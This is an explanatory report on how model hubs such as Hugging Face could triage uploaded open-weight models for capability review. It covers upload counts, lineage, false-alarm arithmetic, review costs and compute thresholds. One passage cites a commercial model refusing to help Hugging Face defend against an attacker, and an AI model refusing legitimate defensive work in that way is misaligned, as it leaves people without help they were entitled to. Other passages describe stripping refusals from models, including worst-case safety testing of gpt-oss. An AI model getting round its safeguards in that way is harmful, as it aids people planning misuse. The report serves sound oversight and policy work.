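# Triage Rules for Deciding Which Uploaded AI Models Need Capability Review

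## What a model hub sees when a model is uploaded

A model hub is a website where people upload AI models for others to download. The best known is Hugging Face, which started in 2016 as a chatbot company. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how it grew into a site commonly called the GitHub of machine learning, after the service where programmers share code. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had more than 18 million users.

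These users mainly share weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on, and the original developer cannot recall the copies.

A capability review tests whether a model could give serious help to a person planning harm, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. Reviews take expert time and computing power, so a hub with millions of models cannot review them all. With a triage rule, a hub would choose which uploads to review based on easily checked signals, such as a model's size or its declared parent. A signal that counts towards reviewing a model is called a trigger. No hub has publicly described running such a rule, but hubs already collect most of the information one would need when a model is uploaded.

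### How many models arrive

Hugging Face says it hosts over 3 million models. The number of public model repositories on the site rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026). That is a net increase of about 2,500 models a day, and the number of uploads is probably higher because some models were deleted. *Hugging Face报告*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), gives about 2 million new repositories for the first ten months of the year, but that total includes datasets and apps.

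Suppose one specialist could review one model in a working day. Keeping up with new uploads would then take 2,500 specialists working every day of the year, not counting the work of reviewing the 3 million models already on the hub.

Download counts are a poor trigger for review because they build up only after publication, and a person who means harm needs to download a model only once. Still, a hub could cover nearly all use by reviewing a small share of models. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026) reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* that 1.5% of repositories on Hugging Face accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, while 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

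### What an upload contains

An upload to Hugging Face is a repository, a folder that keeps a history of every change. The table sorts the repository's usual contents and the uploading account by how much the hub has to trust the uploader.

| Part | What it holds | What the hub can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | The numbers themselves, in named blocks of a given shape | The hub can read them, count them and compare them with known models |
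| Configuration file | The model's architecture, such as the number and width of its layers | The hub can read it and check it against the weight files |
| Tokenizer | The table that cuts text into the units a language model works on | The hub can read it and compare it with other models' tokenizers |
| Model card, text | The uploader's description: intended use, limitations, training details | The uploader's word |
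| Model card, data fields | Task, language, licence, training datasets, tags, parent model | The uploader's word |
| Evaluation results | Scores on standard tests | The word of the uploader or of another user |
| Account | Name, affiliation, join date, earlier uploads | The hub's own logs for dates and uploads; the user's word for the rest |

An uploader can put false values in a configuration file, but this will usually break the model, because other people's software needs the right values to load the weights. False information in the model card has no such effect. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends many fields, including `base_model`, which names the model that the upload derives from, and `base_model_relation`, which records the kind of derivation. A model works just as well with these fields empty, and many uploaders don't fill them in. Hugging Face also offers a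 tool that lets a coding agent handle the upload, the card and the data fields, so a tidy and complete card now takes very little effort and is weak evidence of care.

Some facts that a reviewer would want are not in the folder. The weights don't record how much computation the training took or what data went into it. The checklist item closest to a statement of training compute is an optional field for carbon emissions, with space for the hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Unless it states otherwise, the report calls a model "open" when people can download the weights.

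### Models made from other models

A large share of uploads are derivatives, which are models made from other models. A model's lineage is the chain of parents behind it. Lineage matters for triage because a derivative can inherit its parent's abilities. If a hub has already flagged a base model as capable enough to worry about, every model descended from it becomes a candidate for review.

In May 2026, Hugging Face added a search filter that can hide four kinds of derivative and show only original models (Hugging Face, 2026). A fine-tune is an existing model with further training. Meditron, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned for medicine. An adapter, such as Alpaca-LoRA for Llama, is a small file of weight changes that works only with its base model. A merge combines the weights of two or more models. Goliath-120B, for example, joined two fine-tunes of Llama 2 into a larger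 model. A quantised copy stores the weights with fewer bits to save space. Official quantised copies of Tencent's Hy3, a model with 299 billion parameters (individual weights), appeared within eleven days of its release, according to the *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026).

The filter does not cover distilled models. A distilled model learns from another model's outputs and need not share any of its weights. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from the weights of a model in Alibaba's Qwen family and learned to reason from text generated by DeepSeek's much larger R1. A hub that compared weight files would trace it to Qwen but find no sign of R1, the source of its reasoning skill.

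A rule based on descent alone can send many models to review. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones every day, or around 8% of the site's daily growth. If a hub reviewed every new Qwen derivative, it would have about 200 cases a day.

### What hubs check today

Hugging Face's documentation has four entries under security: access tokens, access controls for organisations, signatures on changes, and malware scanning. Only the malware scan checks the uploaded files for danger, and it checks only for malicious code. Pickle, an older file format for weights, can carry code that runs when somebody opens the file, which is one reason the company steers uploaders towards a safer format called safetensors. The scan protects the downloader's computer. A model that could talk a novice through a laboratory procedure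 would pass it, because that ability is in the model's weights and involves no malicious code.

Hugging Face also has content rules. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), it put consent at the centre of its revised policy and said it preferred users and repository owners to settle conflicts between themselves, with staff "intervening only when necessary". The policy also prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or to generate malicious code, although enforcement looks uneven, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. This prohibition depends on what a model was designed to do, whereas a capability review assesses what it can do, which for a general-purpose model may include much that nobody designed it for.

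Uploaders can also gate a model, so that users must meet certain conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face recommends gating models with "dual-use concerns", meaning models that could be used for both good and harm. But the uploader normally decides whether to gate a model, and may be less likely than others to think it necessary.

Beyond this, hubs depend on complaints. Gorwa and Veale describe one such case, GPT-4chan. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board, let it post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Researchers protested. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, proposed keeping the model up with more disclaimers and without its one-click features. Staff later decided to block access entirely. The company had no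 content policy that covered the case, and anyone could download a copy until the block. The model attracted attention because Kilcher had publicised it in a video, so a dangerous biology model with an unremarkable name and few downloads would probably have gone unnoticed.

Gorwa and Veale also explain why a hub cannot simply copy social media's moderation methods. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it. A model contains content in a sense, since it may have memorised parts of its training data, but it is also a tool whose output depends on what each user puts in.

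Much of the political pressure on Hugging Face in 2026 concerned its apps, called Spaces, which run in the visitor's browser on the company's own site. On 30 July Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to Delangue about Spaces that people had used to make sexual deepfakes of women and children. She cited tests by the watchdog AI Forensics, in which seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a photographed woman. In a separate check of nearly 500 Spaces, 3% showed signs of moderating their output. Hassan asked what review and approval process the company applied before such a Space, or another hosted tool, became public, and whether it ran any automated filters. She raised downloadable models mainly in her last question, about how a victim can report a tool.

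Her question about review before publication arguably matters more for weights than for apps. A hub can switch off a misbehaving app and, in principle, monitor its inputs and outputs, although Hugging Face has reportedly replied that filtering across the whole platform is not technically possible. Downloaded weights run on someone else's machine, so removing them from the hub stops new downloads from that page but leaves every existing copy in place.

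### Proposals for more, and the case against

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), which the nonprofit expanded in 2024 to cover hosting services, is the closest published proposal to a triage rule. It suggested that hubs could review models "meeting specific criteria" before hosting them, but did not name the criteria. Reviewers would have checked that the documentation was complete and looked in it for evidence that the developer had assessed the risks. They would not have tested the model, so the hub would again be relying on the uploader's word. Partnership on AI saw difficulties even with this limited review. Developers often release work in many small revisions, and a check before each one would slow them down. A hub that approves models in advance might also start to look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform.

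Other proposals put the duty on developers and governments. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want the openness of each release to depend on a rigorous risk assessment, and complain that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. A hub could use such assessments where they exist, but nobody will have written one for a hobbyist's merge. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the US government should extend its voluntary testing programme to open weights, which it apparently leaves out, and ban models that fail. MacCarthy cites Hugging Face as a place where a ban could be enforced, since most people would have to get the weights from a site like it or run them on a large cloud service.

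The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has looked at the narrower problem of tracing where a model came from. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares the available methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, because they are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. The institute's researchers think the main barrier to adoption is likely to be implementing the methods and integrating them with the platforms that distribute models. This is expert judgement rather than measurement, but if they are right, hubs could begin tracing lineage before the methods are perfect.

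In the summer of 2026, after reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models, more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Huang, who co-wrote an open letter on the subject, argues that open models spread access to AI and let universities, small firms and public institutions build on advanced systems without training their own. Mozilla points to speech models for the Māori language, which has little commercial market, and to a model that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on a farmer's phone without a signal. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had used an open Chinese model to defend itself after a commercial model refused to help.

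One practical objection to a ban is that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so it would mostly stop people who obey the law. MacCarthy answers that a banned model would still be harder to get and less attractive to use, even if copies kept circulating. For a hub, the speed of copying mainly means that a review before publication can do much more than one that starts a week later. Another objection is that testing is pointless because anyone can strip the safeguards out of an open model, sometimes in minutes. This applies to tests of whether a model refuses requests, but not to a capability review in which the reviewers first remove the safeguards and then measure what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that kind of worst-case test for open-weight releases.

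Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, offers a more careful version of the defence in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He would let developers publish by default and have governments block a model only on clear evidence that its release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with what people can already use, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. A single hub would find the second condition hard to meet, because a model it rejects may move to another site. Buytaert wrote that as of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open model that met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would. Capability reviews are an obvious source of such evidence.

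Buytaert opposes blocking models without strong evidence, but a hub can review a model without blocking it. He would also make distributors responsible for the provenance and file integrity of the models they host. To meet that responsibility, a hub would have to build much of the lineage record that a triage rule needs.

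## Setting the target and counting the errors

Before a hub can judge any trigger, it has to decide which uploads the trigger should find. It could look for models that have a dangerous capability, models that add to what people can already download, or models with their safeguards removed. These targets overlap less than one might expect, so a rule that works well for one can miss most of another.

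### Choosing a target

The simplest target is a fixed level of capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one from OpenAI's safety framework, under which a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards making known biological threats.

For open weights, the threshold has to apply to what a model can do after tampering. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained a copy to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible at biology and hacking. On one set of biology questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy beat the human experts. But the copy still did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. By this standard, a triage rule that ignored gpt-oss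 would not have missed a model above the threshold.

More models cross a fixed threshold every year. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three molecular biology tasks, such as programming a laboratory robot. All eight beat the median human expert, including two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The tasks cover only some of the steps towards a weapon, so the result doesn't show that either model is dangerous. But a hub that set its threshold at the median expert's score would have to count every derivative of Qwen3.5 that kept the skill as above it.

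The second possible target avoids this by measuring what an upload adds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus in favour of judging openness by "marginal" risk, the change in risk compared with existing alternatives. For a hub, the natural comparison is with models anyone can already download. Gpt-oss was a borderline case on that measure. Wallace and colleagues found that it matched or slightly outperformed the best open models in biology, but they had not retrained those models in the same way, so the true gap was probably smaller.

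This target excludes copies. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases before users received the update. A second upload of GLM 5.3 has the same ability as the first, so it adds almost nothing.

But the point of comparison keeps moving. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that open models trail proprietary ones by only 6 to 12 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several of twelve AI companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the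 industry.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept the warning about compounding and want developers to check periodically whether the threshold should move. They still use the marginal comparison to decide how much testing a release needs, with simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier. Some of them work for Z.AI, which makes GLM 5.3 and so has a stake in the answer. A hub could limit the drift by comparing uploads with the best model available on a fixed date instead of last month's best.

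Models with their safeguards removed are easier to count. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs found 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Uploads peaked at 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026, or between 1% and 1.5% of the site's net growth. But 41% of the entries have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop. Intact refusals are also weak evidence of safety, since Wallace and colleagues cut gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero without harming its abilities.

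The table takes four invented uploads and shows which would count as misses if a triage rule let them through.

| Upload | Target: dangerous capability | Target: adds to what people can download | Target: safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first open model that can guide a novice to a known pathogen, refusals intact | Miss | Miss | Not a miss |
| A compressed copy of it, a month later | Miss | At most a slight miss, if it runs on cheaper hardware | Not a miss |
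| A version of it with the refusals stripped out | Miss | A slight miss, since it saves users some work | Miss |
| A small, weak chatbot with the refusals stripped out | Not a miss | Not a miss | Miss |

Dangerous capability, measured with the safeguards off, is probably the best target for a hub. Nobody can tell what a model adds without first finding out what it can do, and stripped safeguards matter mainly when the model has a dangerous capability. One review can cover all faithful copies of a model, to keep them from filling the review queue. An upload then needs review if it has a dangerous capability and no earlier review covers it.

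### Why most alarms are false

A triage rule can miss a model that needs review or flag one that doesn't. Sensitivity is the share of models needing review that the rule flags. Specificity is the share of models not needing review that it doesn't flag. Precision is the share of flagged models that need review, so when it is low, reviewers spend much of their time on models that didn't need it.

In an invented example, a hub receives 10,000 uploads in a week, and 10 of them need review. A trigger with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 9 of those 10, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990, or about 500 models. Reviewers therefore receive about 509 models, of which 9 need review, so precision is 1.8%.

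The cause is the base rate, the share of all uploads that need review. Here it is 0.1%, so models that don't need review outnumber those that do by 999 to 1, and even a small error rate among them produces a flood of false alarms. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If 100 of the 10,000 uploads needed review, the same trigger would have a precision of about 15%. A hub looking for models with stripped safeguards would be in roughly that position. At a base rate of 0.1%, specificity would have to be about 99.91% for half the flags to be right.

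10a Labs' work gives a rare real figure for precision. Its searches, by keyword and through the pages of known producers, found 17,727 candidate repositories. GPT-5 classified 12,360 of them, about 70%, as connected with the removal of safeguards. That figure is high partly because people who strip out refusals often advertise it. It could also be too high or too low if GPT-5 misclassified repositories.

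The search can't measure sensitivity, because a stripped model with a bland name and an unknown maker would not have been among the 17,727. Any hub will have the same problem, and the only direct way around it is to review a random sample of the uploads that no trigger flagged.

### Adding a second check

The hub in the example could run a second check on the 509 flagged models before anyone reviews them. If this check has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it keeps about 8 of the 9 models that need review and about 5 of the 500 false alarms, which leaves 13 models for the reviewers. Precision rises to 62%, but total sensitivity falls to 81% because both checks now have to flag a model (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

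This arithmetic assumes that the checks' errors are independent. Among models that don't need review, those that the first check wrongly flags must be no more likely than the rest to be flagged by the second. Among dangerous models, those that the first check misses must be no more likely than the rest to be missed by the second. If both checks use the model card, their errors probably won't be independent. For example, a harmless model for teaching virology could trigger both a keyword search and a classifier that uses the same description.

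If the second check were used alone on all 9,990 models that don't need review, it would wrongly flag about 100. In the extreme case, all of those are also among the first check's 500 false alarms, so they all stay in the queue.

| Rule | Models flagged | Of these, need review | Precision | Total sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 509 | 9 | 1.8% | 90% |
| Both checks, independent errors | 13 | 8 | 62% | 81% |
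| Both checks, errors on the same models | 109 | 9 | 8% | 90% |

Sensitivity does not drop in the last row, because the second check misses only the dangerous model that the first also misses. But the queue is eight times as long as the hub planned for.

A hub more worried about misses could flag a model when either check is positive. If the checks' errors are independent, sensitivity would rise to 99%, and the hub would flag about 600 models a week. If both checks miss the same models, sensitivity stays at 90% despite the second check. Two checks that read the model card would both fail on an empty one, so a hub does better to pair a check on the card with one on the weights.

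### When a review is worth its cost

A hub should review a model when

chance that the model needs review × harm that a review would avert > cost of the review

A model flagged only by the first check has a 1.8% chance of being dangerous. If a review costs $10,000, reviewing such a model pays for itself when catching a dangerous model averts more than about $565,000 of harm. For a model flagged by both independent checks, the threshold is about $16,000. For a model the first check did not flag, it is about $95 million, because only one of the roughly 9,500 such models needs review.

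The formula includes only the harm that a review would prevent. If an equally capable model is already on another site, blocking this one prevents little harm. The marginal comparison therefore still belongs in the rule, even if the hub's target is capability.

The formula can be impractical for biology. A pandemic could cost trillions of dollars, and a large enough estimate of harm implies that the hub should review every upload, which it can't do. It can still rank uploads by expected harm averted per dollar of review and review them in that order until the money runs out. The ranking needs only a rough idea of how models compare, so it is more robust than the dollar figures.

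In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) reason similarly about what European regulators may demand of AI developers. They weigh the information a test provides against its burden, and suggest starting with cheap tests that a dangerous model would be expected to pass. Their example is HonestCyberEval, which shows a model the section of code where a flaw has been planted. A model that still can't exploit the flaw is unlikely to exploit one in real conditions. Success is only weak evidence of danger, so a model that passes goes on to more realistic and expensive tests. A hub could use this scheme if it first disables refusals, which a cheap test may otherwise score as inability.

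### What a review costs

Nobody appears to have published a price for reviewing one uploaded model, but figures exist for the main components. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the cost of running general ability tests, which use methods similar to those of tests for danger. Running one model through one test costs from under $1 to nearly $11,000. Running nine models through nine tests cost about $40,000, or roughly $500 per model per test. Running each test eight times to get reliable results would cost about $320,000.

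Fixed-question tests can shrink a hundredfold or more and still rank models in nearly the same order. Tests in which a model carries out long tasks with tools can shrink only about two- to threefold. It is therefore realistic to run the first stage of triage with little compute, but much less realistic to do so for the final stage.

Specialist tests also take expert time to build. For ABC-Bench, biologists spent 175 hours on the tasks to provide a human baseline and were paid $200 per finished task. Liu and colleagues then ran each model ten times on each task. A hub could reuse such a test for every later upload, but it will less often be able to reuse a developer's own results. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four evaluation practices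 they propose.

Tampering can add far more to the cost. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time. No hub could spend that much on each upload. Removing the refusals is much cheaper, and for most models a hub would probably have to limit itself to that.

Staff are a large part of the cost. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimated what the government's AI testing centre would need to do its job properly. It put the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, or roughly $1,600 per working day. It also budgeted $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running the evaluations.

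The number of days a review takes is less clear. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen compiled partly with AI, gives the time that outside testers had with new commercial models: three weeks for GPT-5, eight days for GPT-5.5, and three working days for one tester of Claude Opus 4.6. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. These figures are calendar time, not hours worked, and the short ones may reflect release schedules more than the time testers needed. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers said they sometimes got days where they used to get weeks.

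At one specialist-day per model, the 509 weekly flags from the single trigger would cost about $42 million a year in staff alone. The 13 that remain after two independent checks would cost about $1.1 million. If each of those 13 took one specialist the full 20 business days, the cost would be about $22 million, well above IFP's annual figure for the government's monitoring and test runs.

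## Parameter count and training compute as triggers

Models with more parameters or more training compute are usually more capable. Parameter count is the easiest trigger to apply because a hub can read it from the uploaded files. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, so it also reflects how much data the model learned from. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have set thresholds based on training compute, but the uploaded files don't record it, so a hub has to estimate it or rely on the uploader's figure.

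### Reading a model's size

A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header lists every block of numbers in the file, with its name, shape and number type. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows how a short program can fetch the header without downloading the weights. The program counts the model's parameters by multiplying the dimensions of each block and adding up the results. For Bloom, an open language model, the total is 176,247,271,424.

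The total can include numbers that training never changed. The file for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, holds 137 million numbers, about 10% more than the model's 124 million trained weights, because it also stores fixed tables that stop the model from looking ahead in the text. An error of that size hardly matters for triage, but quantised copies can cause a much bigger one. Some formats pack eight 4-bit weights into a single 32-bit number, so a program that counts stored numbers gets an eighth of the true total. To correct for this, the hub has to read the compression settings in the configuration file.

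A mixture-of-experts model has both a total and an active parameter count, because it uses only a few of its many groups of weights, called experts, for each token (a word or part of a word). Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active per token. The header gives only the total, so to work out the active count the hub also needs the configuration file, which states how many experts the model has and how many it uses at a time. A size trigger should probably use the total, because a cut-off based on active parameters would treat Qwen3-235B-A22B like an ordinary model with 22 billion parameters, which is likely to be weaker.

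An adapter file is small even when its base model is large. Suppose the base model has a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. The common LoRA method stores an adapter's changes to that table as two thin tables, which the software multiplies together. If each is 16 numbers wide, they hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the original. A hub that counted only the parameters in the file would rate an adapter for a 400-billion-parameter model as a tiny model. It should add the size of the base model, which the adapter's configuration file normally names. If that name is wrong, the shapes of the thin tables still narrow down which models the adapter could fit.

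Large models usually come in several files, with an index that records where each block is. When all the files are in one repository, the hub adds them up. Counting is harder when the parts are in different repositories, as with an image generator that borrows its text-reading component from another project. A hub that counted each repository separately would treat one model as two smaller ones. For language models, the header usually shows when layers are missing, because block names contain layer numbers. For example, `h.10.ln_1.weight` in GPT-2's header belongs to layer 10. If the configuration file describes 80 layers and the repository holds only the first 40, the hub can tell that half the model is elsewhere and apply the trigger to the full size.

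### Estimating training compute

For a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains where the 6 in the formula comes from. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4 more. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the training texts, but this is usually minor. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

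Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP

Now suppose somebody fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The fine-tune adds less than 0.01% to the original training compute. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves 20% to 60% of a chip's peak. At 40%, the original training would take 1,000 chips 18 days, and the fine-tune would take one chip about 29 hours. Training an adapter takes roughly a third less compute than the fine-tune because the base weights stay fixed.

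For a mixture-of-experts model, the compute formula uses active parameters rather than total parameters. If Qwen3-235B-A22B had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training compute would be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total parameters would give 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold for the most advanced models.

A hub can read a model's parameter count from its files, but not the number of tokens it was trained on. It can still estimate a rough ceiling on training compute by assuming a high token count. Developers now train on up to tens of trillions of tokens. If the hub assumes 40 trillion, a dense model needs about 42 billion parameters to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the hub can rule out most smaller models. At 10²³ FLOP, the same assumption gives only about 420 million parameters, so the hub can rule out very few models by size alone.

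Developers can also disagree about which computation to count. Under the EU's guidelines, as summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a developer must count the computation used to generate its own synthetic training text, even text it later discards. It can leave out failed experiments and synthetic text that was already public, and its estimate must be accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic text altogether, partly because an auditor can't easily tell which model wrote it.

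### The legal thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Duties for general-purpose AI, such as documentation and a copyright policy | Duties enforceable since August 2026; the guidelines themselves are not binding |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks and report incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
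| EU guidelines, for people who modify a model | More than one-third of the original model's training compute | The modifier takes on a provider's duties | As for the first row |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Safety and transparency duties for frontier developers | In effect from January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar duties | Signed in December 2025 |
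| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the EU's lower threshold at 10²³ FLOP. The Commission says this is typical for a model with 1 billion parameters and a large training dataset. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²², according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. A model with a narrow purpose, such as transcribing speech, falls outside the rules even if it exceeds the threshold.

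The 10²⁵ threshold is in the Act itself and creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the ordinary duties, but they lose that exemption once their model counts as a systemic risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

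None of this obliges a hub to run a triage rule. Under the guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository is still its provider, and the host does not take on the developer's duties.

The 10²⁵ figure may change. France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on local companies, and the Commission can revise it without new legislation (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed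 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

The revoked US order set its threshold a thousand times lower for biological models than for other models, since a specialised model may be risky at a size that would be ordinary for a chatbot. No other rule in the table adjusts for subject matter.

### Why the one-third rule misses fine-tunes

Somebody modifying the 7-billion-parameter model would have to use 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP to cross the EU's one-third threshold. That means training on 5 trillion more tokens, 5,000 times as many as in the example. At the same chip efficiency as before and an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, this training would cost about $290,000.

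If a modifier can't find out how much compute the original model took to train, the guidelines use one-third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For ordinary general-purpose models, that is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The 7-billion-parameter model would still need about 800 billion tokens of further training to reach it.

The Commission intended the rule to have this effect. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that, in the guidelines, the Commission expects few current modifications to qualify. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that businesses making small changes should not be "unduly burdened". The rule is a sensible way to allocate paperwork, but it is little help in judging which models are dangerous. Fine-tuning on a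 small, well-chosen dataset could remove a model's refusals or add a harmful skill with a tiny fraction of the original compute.

A hub could instead count all the compute used to produce an upload, including the original developer's. Every fine-tune of the 7-billion-parameter model would then inherit 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP and exceed the 10²³ threshold. This rule would flag nearly all derivatives, including many of the roughly 200 Qwen derivatives uploaded each day. The hub would also need to know each model's parent, and with that information it could simply check whether the parent is a flagged base model. A compute trigger is therefore most useful for new base models, which have no parent to check.

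### How well size and compute predict ability

Training compute is linked to ability, and the research group Epoch AI uses that link to estimate undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is fairly close for a quantity that varies by many orders of magnitude between models.

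The link shifts over time because developers keep finding ways to train more efficiently. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and found gains that were higher but broadly consistent with earlier work. At one halving every eight months, the compute requirement falls about 23-fold in three years. A level of ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take around 4.4 × 10²³ in 2026, which is less than the training compute of the 7-billion-parameter model in the example. The 2024 paper's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the three-year factor could be anywhere from about 6 to 150.

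Ho, Denain and colleagues also score models on a single scale of ability, which can help identify capable models that a compute threshold misses. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini score 2.29 and 2.47 at their highest settings, yet Epoch AI thinks both are probably below the threshold because they are small. If so, the threshold covers GPT-4.5, the weakest of the three, but not the other two. All three are proprietary models from 2025, so a hub would not have received them, but developers of open models can use the same training methods. Small open models at the end of 2026 are probably more capable for their size than these scores suggest.

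The mini models do so well partly because they generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. This takes inference-time compute, the computation used to run a model. Ansari points out that legal thresholds don't count it, and suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. Whoever downloads an open-weight model decides how much inference-time compute to use. A hub can't see this at upload, but a capability review can allow for it by giving the model plenty of time to reason.

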